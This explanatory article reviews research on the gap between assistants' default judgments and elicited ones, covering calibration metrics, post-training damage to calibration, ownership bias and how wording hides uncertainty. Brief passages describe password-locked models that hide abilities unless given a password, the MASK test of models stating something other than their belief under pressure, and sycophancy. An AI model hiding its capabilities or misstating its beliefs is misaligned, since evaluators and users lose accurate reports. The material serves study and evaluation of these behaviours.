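# The gap between what chat assistants can judge and what they say by default

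## Latent, default and elicited judgment

Chat assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained to answer questions and carry out requests. People ask them for judgments as well as facts, such as whether a plan will work, how likely an event is, or which side of an argument is stronger. An assistant's default reply to such a question is not always the best one the underlying model can produce. Asking for a number, asking several times, adding a search tool or correcting the answers statistically can sometimes bring out a better one. The difference in quality is called an elicitation gap, a term from the testing of AI systems for dangerous abilities.

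In an invented example, a bakery owner describes her plan for a second shop and asks an assistant whether it will work. The assistant replies that the plan "could well succeed" and lists a few risks. Someone else then gives the same plan to the same model in twenty fresh conversations, each time asking for the probability that the second shop will make a profit within two years. The answers average 20%.

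"Could well succeed" is the model's default judgment, its answer to a plain question in the ordinary product with no special prompting or tools. The 20% is an elicited judgment, which somebody got from the same model with extra effort. Here that meant repeated sampling, but better prompts, tools, statistical correction and further training also count. A latent judgment is one the model is inferred to have had all along, in this case a low estimate that was available even in the conversation where the owner got her encouraging reply. Researchers infer latent judgments from elicited answers or from a network's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs), and they disagree about whether a model always has one.

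The case does not yet contain an elicitation gap, which requires a measured difference in quality. Nobody knows how the bakery will do, and the encouraging reply may have been the better one.

### How an assistant is made

Developers build a chat assistant from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first collect examples of good replies and train the model to produce similar ones. Human raters then compare replies to the same request, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply the raters would prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that its replies score well with the reward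 model. For tasks like mathematics and programming, a program that checks the answer can supply the reward instead.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the reinforcement learning step as a trade-off. Training looks for the distribution of replies with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

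new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the base model is four times as likely to tell the bakery owner "probably not" as "it could well succeed", and the reward model scores the friendlier reply two points higher. With β at 1, the friendlier reply becomes about 1.8 times as likely as the blunt one (e² divided by 4). With β at 2, which keeps the model closer to where it started, the blunt reply is still about 1.5 times as likely as the friendlier one. The bakery's actual prospects affect this result only to the extent that the raters knew about them and cared.

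Neither setting removes the blunt reply. If these were the only two possible replies, the model with β at 1 would still give the blunt one about 35% of the time. So a model's default answer can change a lot while repeated sampling can still produce the older one. The formula describes an ideal solution, and real training only approximates it.

### Scoring a forecaster

A single forecast is nearly impossible to grade, because an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. Grading requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are two separate things to grade.

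Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster rates 70% likely turn out to be true. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

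Two scores recur in the research. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, a study which found that post-training harms calibration, use both. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

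Lower is better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts the forecasts into groups of similar confidence (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten groups of equal width), takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (group size / N) × |frequency in group − average confidence in group|

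The table works through five invented forecasts. The last two columns show the same forecasts after a mechanical correction.

| Event | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared error | Stretched probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | yes | 0.1600 | 88% | 0.0144 |
| B | 55% | yes | 0.2025 | 73% | 0.0729 |
| C | 45% | no | 0.2025 | 27% | 0.0729 |
| D | 40% | no | 0.1600 | 12% | 0.0144 |
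| E | 35% | no | 0.1225 | 4% | 0.0016 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | | 0.170 | | 0.035 |

This forecaster ranks events perfectly. In all six pairs of an event that happened and one that did not, the event that happened has the higher probability. But the probabilities are poor because they are all close to the middle. A and B have an average confidence of 57.5% and both happened, a gap of 42.5 points. C, D and E have an average confidence of 40% and none happened, a gap of 40 points. Weighting the gaps by group size gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.425 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.41, which is very poor.

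The correction raises the odds of every forecast to the fifth power. For example, a probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, which become about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. The ranking of the events does not change, but the Brier score falls from 0.170 to 0.035. A forecaster who gave 40% to all five events would have an ECE of zero, since two of the five happened, and a Brier score of 0.24. The correction could never make that forecaster useful, because it would move all five probabilities together.

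The example makes the method look better than it should because I chose the fifth power knowing the outcomes. A proper correction fits the power on one set of questions and applies it to another. ECE also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. With all five in a single group, average confidence is 47%, the observed frequency is 40%, and the ECE of these same bad probabilities drops to 0.07.

### Where the term "elicitation gap" comes from

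The term is used in the evaluation of AI capabilities, where testers worry about underestimating what a model can do. If a model fails when asked to break into a computer, it may lack the skill, or the cause may be a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a refusal that a little extra training would remove. The term was in use by March 2024, when METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, tried to measure the gap.

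METR tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, system repairs and hard science questions. In a simple agent program that let the model run commands, the base model solved about 5%, and the post-trained version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved about 30%. METR then improved the scaffold, which is the software around a model that adds things like tools, repeated runs or checking. METR's best agent generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. It solved 38%, but the gain over 30% was not statistically significant. METR warned that its staff had spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so the gap between 5% and 30% may be too large.

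Other testers have found larger effects from scaffolds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from cybersecurity in which earlier tests had underestimated a model. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the model exploited 71% of a set of software vulnerabilities at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats elicitation as unlocking or enhancing abilities latent in a finished model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that found the gains from elicitation comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute.

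Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces a numerical upper bound on how models will score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. Establishing that bound is hard even in principle. There is always another way to improve a model's performance, so, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes, it is unclear how much elicitation is enough.

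The term changes when it is applied to judgment. The default answer matters in itself because it is what the bakery owner gets, whereas a tester measuring the most a model can do can ignore it. The role of post-training also changes. In METR's experiment, post-training closed most of the measured gap, because a base model is bad at following instructions and using tools. With judgment, it may also open a gap if raters prefer agreeable or hedged replies.

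Judgment is also hard to measure. A break-in succeeds or fails, but no single test score defines good judgment. The Brier score works for forecasts of events that resolve soon, but it can't grade career advice or the candour of a comment on somebody's novel. Even for forecasts, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that developers have plenty of training data for predicting tomorrow's news but will have no ground truth for events more than a year away, and will have to fall back on human feedback. That is a problem because human feedback is itself a suspected cause of the gap. A gap in judgment therefore means little until the researcher names the measure, such as the Brier score for forecasts or the rate at which a model changes its answer to suit the user.

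Poor calibration is hard to place in METR's guidelines for testers (2024), which sort failures into "spurious" ones, which a small fix removes across nearly all tasks, "real" ones, which have no obvious fix, and tradeoffs, where a fix for one kind of task causes trouble on another. METR lists poor calibration as a "real" failure. But it also treats errors that mostly run in the same direction as a sign of a spurious failure, and the forecaster in the table always errs toward 50%. One formula corrected most of that error. Some poor calibration is therefore probably spurious by METR's own test, but some is not, because a formula that adjusts a model's confidence can't help if that confidence bears no relation to the truth. METR calls its categories reasoned guesses that it had not tested by experiment, and notes in its overview of the guidelines that sorting failures wrongly can bias a result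 either way.

Any measured gap also applies only to the model and configuration tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) extend this idea to published studies, and credit the model-level version to METR, AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation group. They searched for papers dated from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models, and kept 18,574 records. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the test date. Of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, 21.2% disclosed whether this reasoning mode was on. A weak result in a paper that omits these details may come from an old model with its best features switched off, and studies of judgment can have the same problem.

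### Three claims that need different evidence

Talk of hidden judgment tends to mix up three claims:

1. The model could answer better with help.
2. The model already represents a better answer.
3. The model represents a better answer and states a different one.

Researchers can show that a model could answer better with help by scoring it with and without the help on questions whose answers they know. METR's scaffold experiment did this, but even 195 tasks may be too few to confirm a gain of eight points, as its last step shows. A higher score with help doesn't show where the improvement came from. A search engine adds outside facts, and a statistical correction adds knowledge of the forecaster's past errors. If the model reaches 20% for the bakery only after reading local business statistics, the better judgment belongs to the model and the statistics together.

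The claim that the model already represents a better answer requires evidence that the help added little. A language model gives some probability to almost any string of words, so the fact that it can produce "20%" doesn't show that it already represents that answer (it can also produce "70%"). Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can practically produce in a limited number of attempts. Some behaviours appear in ordinary sampling, some are rare in a single attempt but appear over many, and some are blocked by barriers such as a long chain of unlikely steps or the need for a tool. They call training elicitation when it makes reachable answers more likely, and creation when it extends what the model can reach.

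This works well for mathematics, where a checker can pick the one correct proof out of a hundred attempts, but less well for the bakery. If one reply in twenty is excellent and the rest are mediocre, nobody can tell which one is excellent until the two years are up.

The average of a model's repeated answers is weaker evidence of a latent judgment than it looks. Twenty answers to the same question that all fall between 15% and 25% suggest a fairly stable estimate. But sixteen answers of 10% and four of 60% also average 20%, although no single run gave that figure. The average may still be the better forecast, since averaging cancels noise, but in the second case the 20% comes from the averaging and not from any single judgment by the model.

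The amount of training needed to bring out an answer is also evidence of whether the model already had the ability to give it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how much generalizable information, in bits, fine-tuning moves from the training examples into the model. If a few bits produce a large improvement, the model probably had the ability already, but if it takes many, the training probably taught it something new. So far, the support for this interpretation comes from toy models.

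Researchers can also test elicitation methods on models they know have a hidden ability. They train a password-locked model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) uses such models to measure how much of the hidden performance fine-tuning can recover without the password. Researchers don't have this certainty about an ordinary assistant, so when fine-tuning improves its forecasts, they still have to decide whether the training elicited an existing ability or taught a new one.

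To show that a model represents one answer and states another, researchers need two answers to the same question and a reason to treat one of them as the model's own view. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), researchers ask the model a factual question neutrally and check that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. They treat that answer as the model's belief. They then pressure the model to say something else and record its statement. Comparing the statement with the belief measures honesty, and comparing the belief with the facts measures accuracy. A model that reports its actual estimate is therefore honest even if the estimate is wrong.

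The belief measured by this procedure is still an answer elicited under conditions that the researchers chose as neutral. Reading the model's estimate from inside the network might be more direct, if a stable estimate exists there.

The bakery case does not show as much. "Could well succeed" may not even contradict 20%, since some people would use those words for a one-in-five chance. The owner's question was also looser than the one about profit within two years, since a shop can survive, and in that sense work, without making a profit by then. The model may also have produced the encouraging sentence without estimating anything, because raters had liked replies of that kind, and arrived at a probability only in the conversations where somebody asked for one. In that case it had no estimate to withhold from the owner.

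## How post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to its answers

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then picking one. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" before the model picks, and treat the probability of the chosen letter as its confidence. This is one kind of intrinsic confidence, which is estimated from the model's own behaviour. Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. A user who doesn't ask usually sees neither. Letter probabilities let researchers compare a base model with the assistant a developer built from it, using the same questions and answer key.

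### Why base models start out calibrated

During its training on text, a base model receives a penalty for every token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after passages of a certain kind "B" follows 70% of the time and "C" the other 30%. A model that gives "B" a probability *p* pays an average penalty of

−0.7 × ln(*p*) − 0.3 × ln(1 − *p*)

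If an answer is correct 70% of the time, the average log loss is smallest, at 0.61, when the model gives that answer a probability *p* of exactly 0.7. Raising *p* to 0.95 increases the loss to 0.93, and raising it to 0.99 increases the loss to 1.39. Statisticians call a loss proper when the model does best by matching the real frequency, and the Brier score is another example.

Predicting how often each answer letter appears in text is not quite the same as predicting how likely each answer is to be correct. The two are close when the prompt looks like an exam paper with printed answers, because printed answers are mostly right.

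A model can also word the same answer in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the argument to meanings by adding up the probabilities of every wording of an answer and comparing the total with how often that answer is right. Nearly all the base models in its tests, including some with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated on this measure when they answered straight away.

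Good calibration does not require much knowledge. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the eight Pythia base models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight scored only slightly better than guessing on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. But their calibration error (ECE) fell steadily with size, as the larger models were less confident in answers they mostly got wrong.

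Kadavath and colleagues made it widely known in 2022 that base models are well calibrated. But Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh point out in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) that this result covers a single series of models before fine-tuning, and that the one fine-tuned model Kadavath's team briefly examined was badly calibrated.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration got worse after post-training. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit OpenAI with first observing this effect. Outsiders could not retrain GPT-4 to find out which part of post-training was responsible.

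*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. On questions where GPT-4 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. The comparison suggested that calibration might improve as models grow, but Plaut and colleagues later found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error across 14 chat models.

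### Six models before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used open-weight models whose developers publish both the base and the post-trained version, so they could make the comparison that was not possible with GPT-4. They chose two sizes from each of three model families: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion).

Each model answered MMLU questions under three conditions. The base and post-trained versions answered from the same plain text prompt, and the post-trained version answered again with its chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's in a product like ChatGPT. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of post-training, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the chat template.

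These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 62.8% | 0.0664 | 0.1706 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 68.8% | 0.1176 | 0.1890 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 69.1% | 0.1666 | 0.2005 |

Post-training makes models more accurate but worsens their calibration. Across all six models, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7 points. Most of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the training, but people use assistants with the chat template, which is worse calibrated than either the base model or the post-trained model without the template.

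The increase in ECE varies widely between models. With the plain prompt, post-training added only 2 points to the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B but 32 points to that of Gemma 3 4B. Without that one Gemma model, the average increase would be about 9 points. Post-training by different companies can do very different amounts of harm to calibration, so "post-training" is too broad a name for the cause.

### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

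Letter probabilities are only one way to get at confidence, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly. They showed a model a question together with one of the four options and asked how likely that option was to be right, then repeated this for the other three. They did this in three ways:

- They asked whether the answer was correct and read off the probability the model gave to "true".
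- They asked for a percentage.
- They asked for a phrase from a seven-step scale running from "very low" to "very high".

They then changed who appeared to have given the answer. One version put the option in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just said it, and the other put it in the user's message. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

| Version | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Seven-step scale |
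|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Post-trained, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

When an answer was labeled as the assistant's, the models' confidence in it was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer toward the user's view, would instead have made the models more confident in the user's answers.

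The bias also appeared on school mathematics problems, questions built around popular misconceptions, and MMLU questions without the list of options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with confidence 8 to 22 points higher for answers in its own turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since it would otherwise have given a different one. That inference is reasonable in ordinary use, where the answer in the assistant's turn is the one the model preferred. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers put each of the four options there, including the three wrong ones, so a model that raised its confidence was relying on a choice it hadn't necessarily made. The wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

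Based on this finding, the researchers' fix is to present the model's answer as something the user wrote when asking for its confidence. This requires no retraining, and anyone can do it by pasting the question and the assistant's answer into a new conversation and asking how likely the answer is to be right. The last row of the table shows the gain. With this fix, the post-trained models did better than the base models on the seven-step scale. On the other two methods they recovered only part of the loss, and for Llama 3.1 70B the percentage method barely improved (from 0.414 to 0.394, against 0.173 for the base model).

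Switching from the assistant's label to the user's mainly lowers confidence, which helps any forecaster whose confidence is too high. A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 198% to 315% with the assistant's label and 135% to 243% with the user's, which is better but still far too high. Within each condition, there was no clear separation between confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones, so the relabelled numbers may be less inflated but not much more informative. All the questions also had known correct answers, so the results may not apply to advice, which has no answer key, or to forecasts of future events, which can be too cautious.

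### Two proposed causes

One explanation is that flaws in the reward model's scoring pass into the assistant during reinforcement learning. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a flaw using RewardBench, a collection of paired replies with the better one marked. They added a random confidence score to each reply, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3), and recorded which reply the reward model preferred.

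The tests covered the reward model ArmoRM and Tulu 2 DPO, an assistant trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, and an assistant trained this way can also score replies. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Comparison | Preferred reply | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply against worse reply, no scores | Better | 92% | 75% |
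| Better reply, high score against low score | High score | 97% | 60% |
| Worse reply, high score against low score | High score | 87% | 59% |
| Better reply with low score against worse reply with high score | Better | 41% | 64% |

In the middle two rows, the replies are identical apart from the number at the end. ArmoRM almost always preferred the reply with the higher number, even when the reply was bad. In the last row, a random number made it choose the worse reply most of the time. Tulu 2 DPO had a weaker version of this bias.

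Leng and colleagues also tested assistants on a set of common-sense questions before and after preference training. The confidence scores the assistants stated were spread across the scale before the training and clustered near the top after it.

This evidence concerns the confidence scores that models state in their replies, so it explains overconfidence in those scores better than overconfidence in the probabilities they assign to answer letters. It is also somewhat artificial, because ordinary preference data rarely contain replies that end with a confidence score, and the scoring models had been trained on few such replies.

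Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training:

reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − average) × (*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the score of the reply without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For a reply one point below average, the signs reverse, so stating high confidence raises the score only when the reply is above average.

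Both repairs lowered calibration error compared with standard training. The best highlighted result was on school mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where the retrained reward model cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Neither repair needs an answer key. Both treat a high reward as a sign that an answer is correct, which will fail on questions where people prefer a wrong answer.

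Xiao and colleagues offer the other explanation, preference collapse. If raters prefer reply A to reply B 70% of the time, a model that reflected their preferences would choose A 70% of the time, but after preference training the model chooses A far more often.

Li and Liu's formula for reinforcement learning shows how this can happen. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, a reward model learns to score A 0.85 points higher (the natural logarithm of 70/30). Training then multiplies the model's odds of choosing A over B by exp(0.85/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If the base model was split evenly and β is 1, the trained model chooses A 70% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, it chooses A 99.98% of the time. If the base model already favoured A by 70 to 30, the trained model chooses A 84% of the time even with β at 1,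 because training adds the raters' preference to the same preference in the base model.

Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency to concentrate on one option carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. This is a large extrapolation, because preference data consist mostly of replies to ordinary requests. Their main evidence is that preference-trained models are badly calibrated on exams and that a different kind of training corrects this.

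Training four models on 3,000 exam questions with correct answers, using the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining, lowered their expected calibration error (ECE) from between 14% and 20% to between 2% and 7% and slightly raised their accuracy. Training harder for accuracy raised scores on the same kinds of exam much further (for example, from 62% to 83%), but ECE stayed around 5% to 10%. A model trained separately on the calibration measure alone drifted toward random guessing, with almost no calibration error and 25% accuracy.

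The paper describes the damage from preference training as universal, but its choice of models can't support that claim. It uses four models chosen for their notably poor calibration, and leaves out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B after finding it decently calibrated.

### Whether the model has lost an estimate

A helpful assistant should often concentrate its probabilities on one answer, though both explanations treat this as a defect. Suppose a model's training data support an 80% chance that the answer is A and a 20% chance that it is B. A base model will write "A" in 80% of its replies and "B" in the rest, because it imitates a mixture of texts. Someone who wants help would rather get the best answer every time, perhaps with a "probably" attached.

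Reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction. Suppose "A" is the right answer 80% of the time and "B" is right the other 20%, and training gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that always writes "A" averages 0.8 points per question, while a model that writes "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20% of the time averages 0.68. Training will therefore move the probability of "A" toward 100%. On a test made up of such questions, the model's confidence is then 100%, its accuracy is 80%, and its ECE is 0.20, while the base model's ECE is 0. The post-trained model could still have an accurate estimate of 80% and give it when asked. ECE computed from letter probabilities misses this because it treats the probability of writing an answer as the probability that the answer is right, and the two differ for a model trained this way.

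Gemma 3 4B, which had the largest increase in the study of six models, looks like an extreme case. With its chat template, it got 58.1% of questions right and had an ECE of 0.421. A model that always put 100% on its chosen letter and was wrong 41.9% of the time would have an ECE of 0.419, so Gemma's ECE is in effect its error rate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe this first test as scoring all four options, but their published Brier scores are too high for that and fit only a score based on the chosen letter.

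If post-training changed only how models choose an answer, asking them for a percentage should recover their original estimate. In the study of six models it did not, and the expected calibration error of stated percentages rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.55 after post-training. But the base models were bad at this too, so percentages are a poor test of what post-training destroyed. The probability of "true" is no better a test, because a model that has learned to give its most likely answer will also favour whichever of "true" and "false" is more likely. Earlier research reviewed by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is divided. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence post-trained models state is better calibrated than their answer probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence tends to be too high.

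Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem by testing discrimination, which is how well the probability of the chosen letter separates right answers from wrong ones. They gave 14 chat models about 21,000 questions from five multiple-choice sets, in two phrasings. Their score is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher probability than a randomly picked wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

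The models were consistently overconfident, but most of them also discriminated:

| Chat model | Questions answered correctly | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |

More accurate models had better discrimination (a correlation of 0.83) but not lower calibration error. The ten most accurate models discriminated better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, question set and phrasing, while the other four did so in only 20 of 40. The journal version, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusions.

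A small experiment showed that the surviving information is useful. The researchers gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for an abstention. They used 20 questions with known answers to choose a threshold for each model, then replaced every answer below it with an abstention. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions, and Llama 3 70B's rose from 35.2 to 46.5.

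Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its own uncertainty without erasing it. Their data support the claim that the information survives well, since the models they tested scored above 50% on discrimination, the score a model would get if it assigned 100% to every answer. But they tested only chat versions, so they can't say how much better the base models discriminated.

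Simple corrections support the same conclusion. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the letters by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. With two options, this raises the odds to a fixed power, like the correction in the invented table of five forecasts, but here the power is below one, which pulls the probabilities toward 50%. Temperature scaling can't change which answer ranks highest, and the fitted number is the only outside information it adds. In the four models that Xiao and colleagues chose for their poor calibration, it removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE on questions like those used to fit it. That share of the error came from the scale of the scores and could not have come from lost knowledge.

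A larger drop in ECE can be less meaningful than a smaller one. *BAS* (2026) reports that a correction curve fitted on validation questions cut ECE on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from between 60% and 90% to low single digits. A model that is overconfident by 60 points is right at most 40% of the time. On such a test, a model could also reach an ECE near zero by giving every answer the same low probability, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

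Concentrated probabilities also affect repeated sampling, one of the main ways to elicit a better judgment. In the 80% example, the base model would answer "A" in about sixteen of twenty fresh conversations and "B" in about four, reflecting its uncertainty. The post-trained model might answer "A" all twenty times. Agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence of a well-founded estimate in an assistant than in a base model.

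### Damage from other kinds of training

Similar damage appears without preference training, which gets most of the blame in these studies. Zhu and colleagues post-trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, in stages and measured calibration along the way. The first stage, supervised instruction tuning on example replies, made calibration worse, and longer training generally did more harm. Examples generated by another AI model did more damage than the more varied examples written by volunteers. Adding reinforcement learning with a reward model afterward did not make calibration significantly worse.

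The reinforcement learning and some of the supervised runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In the supervised stage, LoRA limited the harm. The reinforcement learning may therefore have looked harmless partly because it used LoRA and because the supervised stage had already done the damage.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports the opposite pattern. A model trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version with only supervised tuning were better calibrated. The paper's theory predicts this, because supervised tuning uses a proper loss and DPO does not. But a proper loss only teaches a model to match the data it sees. If training repeats a few examples that all sound alike, the model can become very confident about them and then be just as confident on other questions. Differences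 in the amount and variety of training data could therefore explain why the two studies disagree, though neither tested this directly.

A related dispute concerns mode collapse, in which a model's replies lose their variety. Some people had blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) after finding that one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, asked for a random number between 0 and 100, almost always gave 97. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on highly rated samples instead of using RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI alignment company Conjecture, repeated the test on a successor that OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the collapse to 97 disappeared. Across four prompts of this kind, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. The post suggests that RLHF preserves some of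 the variety because it penalizes moving away from the base model, which ordinary fine-tuning usually does not.

Conjecture wrote its post before OpenAI's GPT-4 results came out, and accepted them in an addendum as a case of RLHF narrowing a model's probabilities. A commenter objected that the RLHF model was far more repetitive in practice, especially in poetry. Measuring variety one token at a time can miss this repetition, because a model may have many choices at each word and still end every story the same way. Four prompts asking for random numbers can't resolve this disagreement, but they do show that supervised fine-tuning can collapse a model's answers without reinforcement learning.

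Models can also be poorly calibrated without any post-training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately, but poorly calibrated when they first wrote out their reasoning. According to the paper's theory, calibration depends on whether a model can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, which is hard when it has to work through the problem to reach an answer. Many current assistants reason at length before they answer, so even a post-training method that did not harm the base model's probabilities could leave them poorly calibrated.

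## How wording hides a model's uncertainty

Most people who use an assistant never see the model's probabilities. They judge how sure it is from phrases like "I think" and "probably", or from their absence, so wording can hide uncertainty even when the probabilities are well calibrated. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes measuring this by comparing how sure a reply sounds with how consistently the model gives the same answer.

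### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

The method scores each assertion in a reply. A second language model acts as the judge and rates the assertion's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give it after seeing only the reply. The researchers then ask the original model the same question 20 more times, and the judge counts how many of the new answers contradict the first one. The share that do not is the model's intrinsic confidence. The score is

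faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

and a reply with several assertions gets the average.

Suppose somebody asks when a bridge opened, and the assistant replies, "It opened in 1931." Of the 20 further answers, 11 agree and 9 give other years, so intrinsic confidence is 55%. The reply contains no sign of doubt, so its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.55. The table compares this case with three others, using invented decisiveness ratings.

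| Reply | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | 1.0 | 55% | 0.55 |
| "I think it opened in 1931, but I'm not sure." | 0.6 | 55% | 0.95 |
| "I think it opened in 1931, but I'm not sure." | 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 |
| "It opened in 1931." | 1.0 | 100% | 1.00 |

The third row shows hedging, because its wording is more cautious than the model's own answers justify. The measure penalizes hedging the same way it penalizes overconfidence.

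The score doesn't depend on the true date, so the second reply still scores 0.95 even if the bridge opened in 1932. Yona and colleagues designed it this way because, they argue, a model often can't tell which of its claims are true but can in principle always access its own uncertainty.

If these scores were simply averaged over many questions, a model that always sounds certain would score well on easy ones, because its average faithfulness would equal its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, average the scores within each band, and give every band equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5 on any set of questions, and they treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence.

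That baseline is too low. A model that attached the same fifty-fifty phrase to every answer would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, even though readers would learn nothing from the phrase. A model that picked its decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 would score 0.67. So a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may mean that a model has learned to express its uncertainty, or only that it has become less emphatic about everything.

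### What prompts can change

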